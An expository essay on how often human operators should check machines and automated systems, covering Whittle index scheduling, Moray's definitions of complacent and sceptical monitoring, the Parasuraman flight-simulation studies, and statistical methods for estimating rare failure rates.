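In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) applied the index to human supervisors. In their simulation, delivery robots travel through a city and sometimes get stuck, for example in a pothole. A stuck robot stays there until one of a few operators takes over its controls. Operators can also help robots that are still moving, which may prevent a fault.

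With up to four robots and two operators, the index policy was at most 13 percent worse than the optimal one. In larger simulations it did better than the simpler rules, the worst of which was to wait for robots to get stuck and then help them in random order. With nine robots and three operators, the index policy took less than two millionths of a second to choose, compared with about a minute for a rule that looked two steps ahead. Dahiya and colleagues also generated 1,000 random versions of the problem at each of three discount factors, and between 940 and 999 of each 1,000 were indexable.

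The software in this model has access to the state of every robot and all the relevant probabilities. It shows the operators which robot to help, so they never have to look at a robot to find out whether it is stuck.

### Learning the index

The operator needs k and λ to calculate a pump's index. More complicated arms require the probability of every change of state. Learning algorithms estimate these probabilities, or the index itself, while scheduling checks. The gambler's original dilemma applies here too, since a source may seem unimportant only because the algorithm has rarely sampled it. A common remedy is to add to each estimate a bonus that shrinks as observations accumulate.

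*Adaptive Scheduling* (2026) uses such bonuses to learn the index for wireless sensors. Some earlier methods required engineers to tune several learning rates by hand or specify the index's range in advance, but the new algorithm avoids this tuning. *Fair and Efficient Scheduling for Sensor Networks via Online Whittle Index Policy* (2026) presents a policy that also learns while polling sensors and aims to share the polling fairly among them.

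The probabilities may also change, for example when the users of a wireless network move. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) estimates them from a sliding window of recent observations and proves an upper bound on the algorithm's regret. *On learning Whittle index policy for restless bandits with scalable regret* (2022) had earlier proved one for learning the index. But low regret does not guarantee an optimal schedule. As Niño-Mora explains, the optimal policy for a restless bandit is usually unavailable even when all the probabilities are known, so researchers measure regret against some other policy.

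Learning also requires the sources to change often. A wireless channel that switches between good and bad many times an hour soon provides enough data, but the coolant pump fails only about once in 1,000 hours.

None of these studies compared people's own choices with the index, so they do not show whether an operator would check machine A before machine B. An experiment with the twenty machines described earlier could distinguish the three rules fairly easily. People who ranked machines by present risk would check the riskier ones 25 times as often as the safer ones, people who followed the index would check them five times as often, and people who took the machines in turn would check them all equally often.

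## Moray's extensions and why optimal checking can miss failures

A human operator forgets her readings, whereas a computer applying an index rule keeps an exact record of when it last checked each machine and what it found. But she can sometimes work out one reading from another. Senders and colleagues had noted both the forgetting and the inference, and Moray developed these ideas from the 1970s on. He later used sampling theory to argue that even an operator who checks at the best possible rate will miss some failures.

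### Forgetting a reading

Even if the level in the storage tank stays the same all afternoon, an operator who has read it once has a reason to look again as her memory of the reading fades. Both Senders' rule and Sheridan's model imply that she needs to read it only once.

Sheridan's model can include this. Say that she has to use the level between looks, that errors cost her C times their square per minute, and that the variance of her memory grows by h per minute, on top of the growth g from the source itself. For a source that drifts like a random walk, the best interval becomes

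T* = √(2c/(C(g + h))).

With C at 0.5, c at 1 and h at 0.1, she should reread a motionless source every 6.3 minutes instead of never. For the earlier source with a g of 0.4, the interval shortens only from 3.2 to 2.8 minutes. Forgetting therefore adds far more looks at slow sources than at fast ones, as in Senders' six-dial experiment. The steady growth in h is a simplification, because new readings also interfere with the memory of old ones.

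Moray noted in 1980 that people can hold about seven items in immediate memory, but only about three when new items keep replacing old ones. An operator who reads six dials in turn may have forgotten the first reading by the time she reaches the last. She also has to remember when each dial is due to be checked, which is harder if the intervals are irregular. If a dial is so noisy that she needs several readings to judge it, her memory of the early ones fades while she collects the later ones, so past some point, waiting for more evidence makes her judgement worse. A display that plots past readings reduces how much she has to remember.

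### Inferring one reading from another

Many readings in a real machine are linked, as bank and heading are in an aircraft, and Moray expected operators to use these links to check their instruments less often.

If two signals have a correlation of r, reading one leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the other's variance unexplained, which is 19 percent when r is 0.9. In the earlier example of a temperature that returns to its average, a look could save at most 20 units. If the operator has just read a second dial that has a correlation of 0.9 with the temperature, and both signals lose their predictive value at the same speed, checking the temperature as well can save at most 3.8 units. If each look carries a penalty of 4 units, she should skip it.

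Moray thought that operators could do better than this by understanding causes. Someone who knows that a fault in one part must produce faults in certain others does not have to examine all of them. But this inference fails when the link it relies on breaks. If the coolant stops flowing while the thermometer is stuck at its normal value, an operator who infers the flow from the reactor temperature will believe the coolant is still flowing. She would find the fault by reading both dials and noticing that they disagree, so she still has to check the flow dial sometimes.

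### What the radar operators looked at

Moray and Richards recorded the eye movements of radar operators in 1979. Once a second they noted which part of the display an operator was looking at, then calculated the chance of each move from one part to another. The average look lengths below follow from the chance that the eyes stayed on the same part, assuming that chance does not depend on how long the look has already lasted.

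| Part of the display | Chance that the eyes are still there a second later | Average length of a look (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter | 40% | 1.7 |
| Target | 49% | 2.0 |
| Console | 56% | 2.3 |
| Tote board | 69% | 3.2 |

The operators mostly looked back and forth between the fighter and its target. They rarely looked at the tote board, a panel of written information, but 23 percent of their looks at it lasted five seconds or more, compared with 3 percent for the fighter. Moray thought the board probably held a lot of information and was hard to read. The looks may have been shorter than these figures suggest, because a record made once a second misses quick looks elsewhere and back.

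A long look at the tote board delays every other look. Moray therefore extended Sheridan's model to several sources by adding this risk to the cost of a look. In his version, the operator looks at a source again when

V(T) − c/T − ΣPⱼ

reaches its maximum. V(T) is what the last reading is still worth after an interval T, and Pⱼ is the chance that source j falls due at the same moment. Moray called this a first approximation. To make the units match, each chance would have to be multiplied by the loss from a late look at that source. The sum then plays the same part as the value of the operator's time in the restless bandit model.

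Moray also worried about sources that rarely change. An operator who almost always finds the coolant pump working may start to treat its failure rate as zero and stop checking. He compared this to conditioning, in which an action that never brings a reward dies out. Psychologists can train behaviour to persist with very few rewards, and he suggested training operators with similar reward schedules. Without such training, he thought, operators would most likely stop checking for rare events.

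Moray accepted that people may check reliable machines too rarely. His later argument was about the evidence needed to show that a particular operator has done so.

### Complacent, sceptical and eutactic monitoring

When an operator misses a failure, investigators often blame complacency. In 1976, NASA's coding manual for aviation incidents defined it as self-satisfaction that makes people less vigilant because they wrongly assume all is well. The aviation consultancy Aerossurance reports in *Complacency* that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75 percent of the track-worker accidents and incidents it reviewed from 2005 on. Aerossurance wondered whether investigators were using "complacency" as a convenient label.

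Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling operators complacent blames them, when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design." They wanted to define complacency by comparing how often an operator checks a source with how often she should.

In 2003 Moray classified operators by how often they check their instruments relative to the optimal rate. A complacent operator checks less often than is optimal, a sceptical one checks more often, and a eutactic one checks at the optimal rate. "Eutactic" comes from Greek words for "good" and "order".

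For the coolant pump, a eutactic operator checks at the best interval, every 10 hours, and loses 0.20 units an hour. An operator who checks every 20 hours is complacent and one who checks every 5 hours is sceptical, and each loses 0.25 units an hour. The sceptic finds failures sooner and will look better after an accident, but loses as much through extra checks as the complacent operator loses through delays.

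Other psychologists have since defined complacency similarly. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe it as "sub-optimal monitoring", which taken literally would include checking too often. They developed a questionnaire to measure a person's general tendency towards complacency. Scores can help predict who will check too little, but researchers still need an optimal rate to establish that someone has checked too little.

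### Why a miss is weak evidence

The argument of Moray and Inagaki has four steps:

1. Complacency means checking a source less often than the optimum.
2. The optimal rate for a reliable source is low, because most checks would find nothing and would take time from other sources.
3. An operator who checks at a low rate isn't looking most of the time, so she will miss some failures that appear and do their damage between checks.
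4. A missed failure is therefore compatible with optimal checking, and does not by itself show complacency.

Suppose a fault in the pump is visible for 30 minutes. An operator who checks every 10 hours has a 95 percent chance of missing it, and one who checks every 20 hours has a 97.5 percent chance, so one miss barely helps an investigator tell the two operators apart. Even if ten such faults occurred, the first operator would miss all of them 60 percent of the time and the second 78 percent.

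The conclusion follows if one accepts the definition in step 1. Someone who uses the NASA definition could reply that complacency is an attitude, so an operator who checks at the right rate out of habit may still be complacent. But a miss would be no better evidence of complacency under that definition, since investigators can't observe the attitude either. Step 3 is weaker, because it depends on how serious the consequences of a missed failure are.

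### The flight simulation

The best-known laboratory evidence for complacency comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, they kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in several tanks while an automatic system monitored four gauges.

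Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave the details in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report for the US Navy. Their 24 participants each completed four sessions of three ten-minute blocks. Sixteen times in each block, a pointer that normally fluctuated around the centre of its gauge shifted off-centre. If the automation detected the shift, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. The fault disappeared after ten seconds whether or not the participant had noticed it.

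The automation caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5 percent) for a quarter of the participants and 9 (56 percent) for another quarter. For the remaining half, it alternated between the two levels from block to block. Parasuraman and his colleagues expected people to form an early opinion of automation whose reliability never changed and then stop questioning it.

The results fitted this prediction. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the variable group detected more automation failures in every later block. It found over 80 percent after the fourth block, while detection in the constant group stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off and left all faults uncorrected, and the constant group improved but still detected fewer than the variable group.

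The reliability of the constant automation made no significant difference, even though one subgroup had two failures to find in each block and the other had seven. This counts against the idea that people adjust their checking to the failure rate. But each subgroup had only six people, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

In the second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues gave participants no other task and found that they detected failures very efficiently whether the automation was constant or variable. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, likewise reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Moray's account also predicts this, because each check then takes attention away from the other tasks, which lowers the optimal rate of checking.

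The experimenters recorded key presses, reaction times and performance on the other two tasks, but not how often people looked at the gauges. A participant who missed a fault may not have looked, or may have looked and not noticed that the pointer was fluctuating around a different point. The experimenters also set no penalty for a missed fault, so nobody could calculate how often participants should have looked. They told people to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, since the gauges were automated, but also to supervise the automation because it was "not completely reliable".

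The strongest reply to Moray is that researchers can fill both gaps. They can record people's checks with an eye tracker and compare them with an optimal rate, so they can test for complacency as he defined it. Moray had proposed something similar in 1980 for control rooms where operators call up each reading on a screen. The computer could log every request, estimate how fast each source changes and remind the operator of anything she had not looked at for a long time. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes such a comparison for a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and its optimal strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the others, which looks like complacency.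 But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it less efficient.

### When a missed failure costs a lump sum

The 10-hour interval for the coolant pump is based on the assumption that a hidden failure costs a little more with every hour. A fault that is visible for only 30 minutes needs a different calculation. Suppose the fault damages the reactor after 30 minutes, at a cost of M, but the operator can prevent this if she sees the fault in time.

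Let d be the time for which the fault is visible. If the operator checks every T hours and T is longer than d, she sees the fault with probability d/T. Her average cost per hour is

c/T + λM(1 − d/T) = λM + (c − λMd)/T.

The interval T appears only in the last term. If c is less than λMd, that term is negative, and shortening the interval lowers the cost until T equals d. She then catches every fault, and more checks would add nothing. If c is greater than λMd, every check costs more than it saves, and she should never look. For one source, one of these two extremes is always optimal.

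When λ is 0.001, d is half an hour and c is 1, the threshold value of M is 2,000. The table gives the average cost per hour.

| Loss from a missed fault, M | Never check | Check every 10 hours | Check every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 2.00 |
| 2,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4,000 | 4.00 | 3.90 | 2.00 |
| 100,000 | 100.00 | 95.10 | 2.00 |

An operator who checks every 10 hours and misses 95 percent of these faults is therefore eutactic only when M is exactly 2,000, because every interval of half an hour or more then costs the same. A eutactic operator misses all the faults if the damage costs less than that, and none if it costs more. Step 3 of the argument holds for failures that cost little or whose cost grows slowly while they stay hidden. It is no excuse for an operator with a single source who misses a failure that could destroy the reactor.

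The all-or-nothing result depends on every fault being visible for the same length of time. If the times instead follow an exponential distribution with the same half-hour average, some faults disappear before any reasonable schedule would catch them. With an M of 100,000, the best interval between checks is about six and a half minutes, and the operator still misses about 10 percent of faults. With an M of 10 million, she should check about every 36 seconds and miss about 1 percent. An optimal monitor can therefore miss even a very serious failure, though this should happen rarely.

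### What the deadline implies for the simulation

The faults in the flight simulation were visible for exactly ten seconds, so the all-or-nothing rule applies fairly well. When the automation left two faults in each ten-minute block, the chance of a new one in any ten seconds was 1 in 30. Scanning the gauges every ten seconds was worthwhile if missing a fault was at least 30 times as bad as making one scan. When it left seven, missing a fault had to be only about 9 times as bad.

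If the participants thought a miss was more than 30 times as bad as a scan, they should have scanned every ten seconds in both conditions, which may be why the sampling model's optimum did not depend on reliability. In that case, at least some of the people with constant automation were complacent. If they thought a miss was less than 9 times as bad, nobody should have looked at the gauges at all, and the people with variable automation were sceptical. The detection rates are the same under either assumption.

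Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the other two tasks, tracking and fuel management, so the people who detected more failures apparently did so with little loss on those tasks. That suggests that scanning took little away from the other work, which favours complacency as the explanation. This evidence isn't conclusive, since in a companion study with the same tasks, fuel management scores varied so much between people that the researchers could not confirm a benefit from automation on that task.

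Real automation usually fails far less often. If the system had caught 99 percent of the faults, a miss would have had to be 375 times as bad as a scan to justify looking every ten seconds. Stopping these checks might be right in a game with no prizes but badly wrong in an aircraft. In practice, the operator may not know the failure rate needed to calculate that ratio.

### Too many sources for one operator

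If an operator misses very costly failures without being complacent, the most likely reason is that she has too much to watch. Suppose she monitors twenty pumps, each with a fault rate of 0.001 per hour. Every fault is visible for 30 minutes and then costs 100,000 units if she has not caught it. To catch every fault, she would have to check each pump every 30 minutes, which is 40 checks an hour. Each check takes five minutes, so she has time for only 12 an hour and can catch at most 30 percent of the faults.

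An operator with twenty pumps can check six of them every half hour and ignore the other fourteen, or spread her checks over all twenty. The expected loss is the same. If she concentrates on six and one of the others fails, an investigator will learn that she hadn't checked it for weeks and may call her complacent, even though no other schedule would have caught more faults on average. A second operator, or a display that halved the time for each check, would double the number caught.

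Overloaded operators may not report that they are overloaded. Tulga (1978) asked people to serve several queues of signals with different values. Moray reported that as the load grew, they concentrated on the busy queues and took less account of what was coming next. When they had more work than they could handle, their performance fell, but they rated the task as less demanding. Moray concluded that they had lowered their standards. An investigator who interviewed such an operator after an accident could easily mistake overload for a relaxed attitude.

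Some operators cope by reducing what they watch. Air traffic controllers studied by Sperandio monitored fewer variables for each aircraft as the number of aircraft grew. When this was no longer enough, they called in a colleague, refused further aircraft or put aircraft on rigid flight paths that needed less checking. A plant operator usually can't choose how many pumps to monitor, so the designer has to compare the number of checks the plant requires with the number one person can make.

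## Failure rates that operators cannot know

To call an operator complacent in Moray's sense, an investigator has to know how often she should have checked. For hidden failures, that depends on the failure rate, λ, which appears in both the best interval for checking the coolant pump, √(2c/(λk)), and the pump's Whittle index. The standard inspection policy in *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* assumes that the whole distribution of failure times is known. Choosing how often to check at random also requires λ. *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity* (Viscolani, 1992) considers inspectors who visit taxpayers unpredictably so that nobody can prepare. If the failure rate is constant, the best frequency of random checks is √(λk/c).

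The examples so far gave the operator a λ of 0.001. In a real plant she would have to estimate λ, most obviously from her own record of checks.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose that every check has found the pump working, over n hours in all. If the failure rate is λ, the chance of such a record is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 percent when λn is 3.0. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore about

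3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A pump with a failure rate above the bound would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, with n as the number of patients.

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 per 1,000 hours. But a pump that fails on average once in 1,000 hours has a 37 percent chance of running that long without failing, and one that fails once in 100,000 hours has a 99 percent chance. The second pump is a hundred times more reliable but only 2.7 times as likely to produce this record.

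To show that the rate is below 1 per 100,000 hours, the operator would need about 300,000 hours of operation without a failure, or 34 years. If the pump failed once during that time, she would need about 474,000 hours in total. Twenty pumps could accumulate 300,000 hours in under two years, but she could combine their hours only if they all had the same failure rate.

### What a wrong rate costs

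At the best interval, checks and hidden failures each account for half of the total cost. If the operator makes the interval m times as long, she divides the first half by m and multiplies the second by m, so her cost becomes

(m + 1/m)/2

times the minimum. Since the interval depends on the square root of λ, a fourfold error in λ gives an m of 2 or 1/2.

| Error in λ, either way | Error in the interval | Cost compared with the minimum |
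|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.06 |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.25 |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.74 |
| 100 times | 10 times | 5.05 |

An operator therefore loses little by being moderately wrong about the failure rate, and she needs to see only a few failures to estimate it that well. After four, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from about a quarter of her estimate to two and a half times it, so she probably loses no more than about 25 percent. Seeing four failures takes about 4,000 hours if a pump fails once in 1,000 hours. If it fails once in 100,000 hours, seeing four takes about 45 years, and until then her estimate may be wrong by orders of magnitude.

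The multiples in the table are the same whether she overestimates or underestimates λ, but the amounts she loses differ. If she mistakes the pump that fails every 1,000 hours for the better one and checks it every 100 hours, she loses 1.01 units an hour instead of 0.20. If she makes the opposite mistake and checks the better pump every 10 hours, she loses 0.101 instead of 0.02. The first mistake wastes ten times as much, so an operator who can't tell which pump she has should lean towards checking often.

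### Updating an estimate

Bayesian statistics can show how far she should lean. If the operator gives each possible λ a probability, her expected cost per hour for rare failures is

c/T + k × (average λ) × T/2,

so the best fixed interval depends on λ only through its average. If she thinks that λ is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.00001, the average is 0.000505 and she should check every 14 hours. This is much closer to the 10 hours that suit the worse pump than to the 100 that suit the better one.

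To update her beliefs, she can describe them with a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ) and whose average is a/b. Starting with this distribution is roughly like having already seen a failures in b hours. If the pump then fails x times in t hours of running, the new average is

(a + x)/(b + t).

If a is 1 and b is 1,000 hours, she starts with an average of 0.001 and an interval of 10 hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the average halves and the interval lengthens to 14 hours. After 9,000 hours without a failure, the interval is 32 hours. If she has found one failure by 10,000 hours, the interval shortens to 23 hours. With an a of 10 and a b of 10,000 hours, she would start from the same average but with more confidence in it. The first 1,000 hours without a failure would then lengthen the interval only to 10.5 hours. *Bayesian inspection model for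 the production process subject to a random failure* uses Bayesian estimates of this kind to decide how often a factory should inspect items on its production line.

The starting distribution, or prior, matters most when there are no failures to learn from. Some statisticians prefer priors that contain as little information as possible, but they disagree about which ones those are. If b is zero and there have been 1,000 hours without a failure, setting a to 1 gives an interval of 10 hours, and setting it to 1/2 gives 14. As a approaches zero, so does the estimated rate, and the operator would never check. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that such priors can give conflicting advice. They recommend using all the available information instead. A plant operator usually has some, such as how long similar pumps have lasted.

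Winkler and colleagues also warn against using cautious upper bounds in later decisions. An operator who used the rule-of-three bound after 1,000 hours without a failure as her λ would check every 5.8 hours. If the pump actually failed once in 100,000 hours, she would lose 0.17 units an hour instead of 0.02, mostly in time she could have spent on other machines.

Adding separate upper bounds on failure rates also makes the total too cautious, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes. If twenty pumps have each run for 1,000 hours without failing, the rule of three gives each pump an upper bound of 3 failures per 1,000 hours, and adding these bounds gives 60 per 1,000 hours for the whole plant. But the chance that none of the pumps failed in that time depends only on the sum of their rates, so the rule can be applied directly to that sum, which gives a bound of 3 per 1,000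 hours.

### Learning only from what she checks

Operators discover silent failures only by checking, so the checking schedule also determines what they find out. If they check rarely, how much they learn from each check depends on whether the failure is still present when they look.

Because a broken pump stays broken, a check that finds it working shows that it has worked since the last check. One check after 100 hours therefore provides as much information about the failure rate as ten checks at ten-hour intervals, if every check finds the pump working. The operator loses little information until the interval approaches the pump's average life. At longer intervals she loses more, because she can't tell when the pump failed and a broken pump can't fail again. Fisher information is a statistical measure of how much information data provide about an unknown rate. For a pump that fails on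 average once in 1,000 hours, checks every 100 hours provide 95 percent of the Fisher information that continuous observation would, checks every 1,000 hours provide 58 percent, and checks every 3,000 hours provide 16 percent.

Some machines fail and recover several times between checks. *An Estimation Method Using Periodic Inspection of Indicators* (2016) deals with inspectors who can tell that a machine has failed since the last inspection, but not how many times. Their information about failures also becomes less detailed as the time between inspections grows.

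The opposite can be true when failures are noticed immediately. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (Ganesaraman and Kulkarni, 2026) studies how to learn the best interval for replacing a whole group of components, such as all the blades in a jet engine. Trying a long interval shows what shorter ones would have cost, because a thirty-day record of failures contains a ten-day one. The paper's algorithms therefore rarely need to try intervals shorter than the best one. An operator who tests a pump only after thirty days has no such record if the pump fails silently.

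Rare checking is much more harmful when faults disappear. If a fault is visible for only 30 minutes, a clean check rules out only faults that began in the last 30 minutes. An operator who checks every 10 hours for 1,000 hours and finds no faults has evidence about only 50 of those hours. The rule of three therefore gives her an upper bound of 60 failures per 1,000 hours, instead of the 3 she would get if faults stayed visible until the next check. Checking half as often would halve the rate at which she gathers evidence.

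The same happens when a machine makes separate decisions and the supervisor can check each one only as it is made. Computer scientists call this apple tasting, after a packer who has to taste an apple to find out whether it is rotten but can't sell it afterward. Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, give the example of a credit card company that can find out immediately whether a payment is fraudulent only by investigating it.

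When the failure rate is unknown, a check can be worth making even if it costs more than it is expected to save on that decision, because it also gives information about the rate. Suppose a machine will make 1,000 decisions, a check costs 1 unit and an unchecked error costs 8. There is an 80 percent chance that the machine errs 1 percent of the time and a 20 percent chance that it errs 20 percent of the time. The average error rate is 4.8 percent, so the first check saves an average of only 0.38 units. A supervisor who considered one decision at a time would never check, so she would never learn which rate applied and would lose 384 units on average. If she checked the first 20 decisions and continued only if she found at least two errors, her average loss would be about 299 units, including the cost of the checks.

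Grant and Leslie recommend a method called Thompson sampling. The algorithm draws one set of values at random, according to their current probabilities, and makes the decision that would be best if those values were true. In this example, it would at first check with a probability of 20 percent, because it checks only when it draws the bad machine. As evidence accumulates, it makes fewer checks just to learn. Grant and Leslie proved that its expected excess loss, compared with a decision-maker who knows the true values, grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, so the average excess per decision shrinks towards zero.

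### Schedules that don't need a rate

An operator who is unwilling to assign any probabilities can use a minimax schedule, which minimizes the worst-case expected cost. Roeloffs (1963), in *Minimax surveillance schedules with partial information*, credits Derman with the minimax schedule for a completely unknown failure distribution.

In the simplest version, each check is perfect and the operator watches the pump for a fixed time. The worst moment for a failure is just after a check. If the pump fails just after check n − 1, the total cost is n checks plus the loss over the whole of the next gap:

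nc + k(tₙ − tₙ₋₁).

To minimize the worst-case cost, she should make this sum equal for every n. Each gap between checks must then be c/k (three minutes for the coolant pump) shorter than the one before. Over 100 hours, the schedule has 63 checks. The first comes after 3.1 hours, the last gap is about two minutes, and the cost can't exceed 64 units no matter when the pump fails.

Checking every 10 hours can cost up to 210 units. But if λ is 0.001, the pump probably won't fail within the 100 hours, and the minimax schedule costs about 60 units on average, compared with about 20 for checking every 10 hours. Few pumps are certain to fail at the worst possible moment, which is the case the minimax schedule protects against.

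Partial knowledge rules out some of the worst cases. Roeloffs assumed that the operator knows one percentile of the distribution, for instance that a tenth of such pumps fail within 500 hours. *Maintenance when Failure Distribution of Equipment is Only Partially Known* (Kander and Raviv, 1974) added the assumption that the failure rate rises with age. Beichelt later extended Derman's work to equipment with a known average life, according to *Inspection and Replacement Models for Reliability and Maintenance* (Chipoyera, 2017). All these methods still require c and k.

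### Judging rare events from experience

Most operators form an impression of how often a machine fails rather than updating a gamma distribution. Psychologists have found that such impressions can make people act as if rare events were rarer than they are.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), gave 100 students pairs of gambles for small sums of money. Half of the students read the odds. The others could click two buttons as often as they liked to see what each one paid before they chose. In the problem most like an operator's, the students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average, and it resembles what an operator gives up to make a check. Of the students who read the odds, 64 percent chose the certain loss, compared with 28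 percent of those who learned by clicking.

The students usually stopped clicking early, after a median of 15 draws per problem. In small samples, people are more likely to see a rare event too rarely than too often. Averaged across the problems, 78 percent of these students saw the rare event less often than its true probability implied. In the problem with the loss of 32, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

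Students also seemed to give more weight to recent draws. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws correctly predicted 75 percent of the choices, compared with 59 percent for the first half. A rare event is unlikely to be among the most recent draws, so this weighting would make people neglect it even after observing for a long time.

Researchers disagree about how much of people's tendency to underweight rare events is psychological. According to Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Fox and Hadar attribute it to sampling error, because people who happen not to see an event judge sensibly from what they saw. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error cannot explain all of it.

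Sampling error alone could be serious for a plant operator. With a λ of 0.001, more than a third of operators will find no failure in their first 1,000 hours, just as they would with a pump that never fails. The plant could help by sharing records from many pumps. If operators also give recent experience too much weight, they would need regular reminders of past failures. These experiments are only a rough guide, however, because the rare events had probabilities of 2.5 to 20 percent per draw and participants gave up nothing by looking. An operator's checks find failures less often and take her away from other work.

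### A fair benchmark

The experimenter who sets up a monitoring task chooses the failure rate and can calculate the best interval between checks from it. The participant doesn't know the rate, so it is unfair to judge her by that interval.

Two participants might start with the gamma distribution described earlier, with an average of 0.001, which is also the true rate. The experimenter's benchmark is therefore a check every 10 hours. In the first 1,000 hours, one participant finds no failures and the other finds two, both of which are quite likely by chance. If they update correctly, the first should now check every 14 hours and the second every 8. The experimenter would call the first complacent and the second sceptical, although both have made the best possible use of their evidence.

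The fair standard for judging a person's monitoring is the best policy given what that person has been told and has seen. Grant and Leslie, like Ganesaraman and Kulkarni, compare their algorithms with an oracle that knows the truth. That comparison helps measure how fast an algorithm learns, but even the best learner falls short of the oracle. A person's shortfall is therefore evidence of poor monitoring only to the extent that a better learner could have avoided it.

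The difference matters for Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation, in which participants had to judge the failure rate for themselves. Someone who missed both faults in a block could easily conclude there had been none. That person might then do best to check less, even if someone who knew the rate would do best to keep scanning.

But a participant who hardly looks at the gauges from the start will have little evidence that they need watching, so by this argument her later neglect will seem reasonable. The experimenter therefore has to judge her policy from the beginning, including whether she made enough early checks to learn the failure rate.

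The experimenter also needs to know what participants believe at the start, and can control this by telling them how the machines were chosen. For example, the instructions might say that half of the pumps fail once in 1,000 hours and half once in 100,000, and that the computer will pick one at random. The best policy is harder to calculate than a fixed interval because each check affects later decisions, but a computer can find it for a short experiment.

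### Rates supplied by the designer

Operators of real machines may not have to learn λ from their own experience alone, because manufacturers test their products and plants pool their records. Such data allow Britain's Health and Safety Executive to use a rate of 0.016 dangerous failures a year in its valve example. When a designer supplies a rate, investigators also have a fairer benchmark, because the operator had access to the same number.

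Estimating a failure rate from observed failures works best for parts that fail fairly often and exist in large numbers. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours, so engineers who tested ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years, on average, for the first failure.

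Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one program's failure rates after successive repairs and estimated that it would take about 340,000 years to find the last bug they needed to remove. Testing can be sped up for software that receives only one input a day, but a flight control system receives ten or more a second.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Ashmore (2014) was more optimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. An operator also needs much less precision than an aircraft certifier, because an estimate within a factor of four is good enough to set her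 checking interval. But even that estimate may be unavailable for very reliable software.

Where a designer has test results, the operator can use them as her prior. If ten failures occurred in 10,000 hours of testing, she can set a at 10 and b at 10,000, and it would take 10,000 hours without a failure in her own plant to halve the estimated failure rate. If the manufacturer tested the pumps with clean water and hers move corrosive coolant, she should give the test results less weight so that her own record changes the estimate sooner.

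## When reliability changes over time

A failure rate can be right when the designer supplies it and wrong a year later. Suppose the coolant pump has averaged one failure in 1,000 hours, and the rate then rises to 25 per 1,000 hours. A check still costs 1 unit and a hidden failure 20 units an hour. The best interval depends on the square root of λ, so it falls to a fifth, from 10 hours to 2. At that interval the operator loses 1 unit an hour. If she keeps checking every 10 hours, she loses

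1/10 + 0.025 × 20 × 10/2 = 2.6 units an hour.

Her hourly loss is 2.6 times the new minimum until she notices the change. Checking every 2 hours from the start would also have been wasteful, because her loss would have been 0.52 units an hour instead of 0.20 while the pump was sound. No fixed interval is right throughout when the process isn't stationary.

### Four kinds of change

**Gradual wear.** A worn bearing vibrates more each month, so the operator can measure the wear and shorten the interval as it grows. *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (2024) sets the time to the next inspection at

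T × a^N × (1 − W/M),

where T is the longest interval allowed, N is the number of defects that are growing, W is the size of the worst one and M is the size at which the machine fails. There is also a minimum interval, to give the crew time to prepare. With T at 100 hours and the constant a at 0.9, one crack halfway to failure gives an interval of 45 hours. Two cracks, the worse one 80 percent of the way, give 16 hours. *Joint Optimization of Opportunistic Predictive Maintenance and Multi-location Spare Part Inventories* (2018) instead times the next inspection so that the chance of a failure before it stays below a limit, much as Elkind's rule does for a needle.

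An update to the pump's control software can suddenly raise the failure rate, without any growing vibration to measure. If the operator knows about the update, she can allow for it. Suppose one update in ten raises the rate to 25 per 1,000 hours. The average rate just after an update is then 3.4 per 1,000 hours, and she should check every 5.4 hours. After 100 hours without a failure, the chance that this update raised the rate has dropped to 1 percent, and the interval is back to 9 hours.

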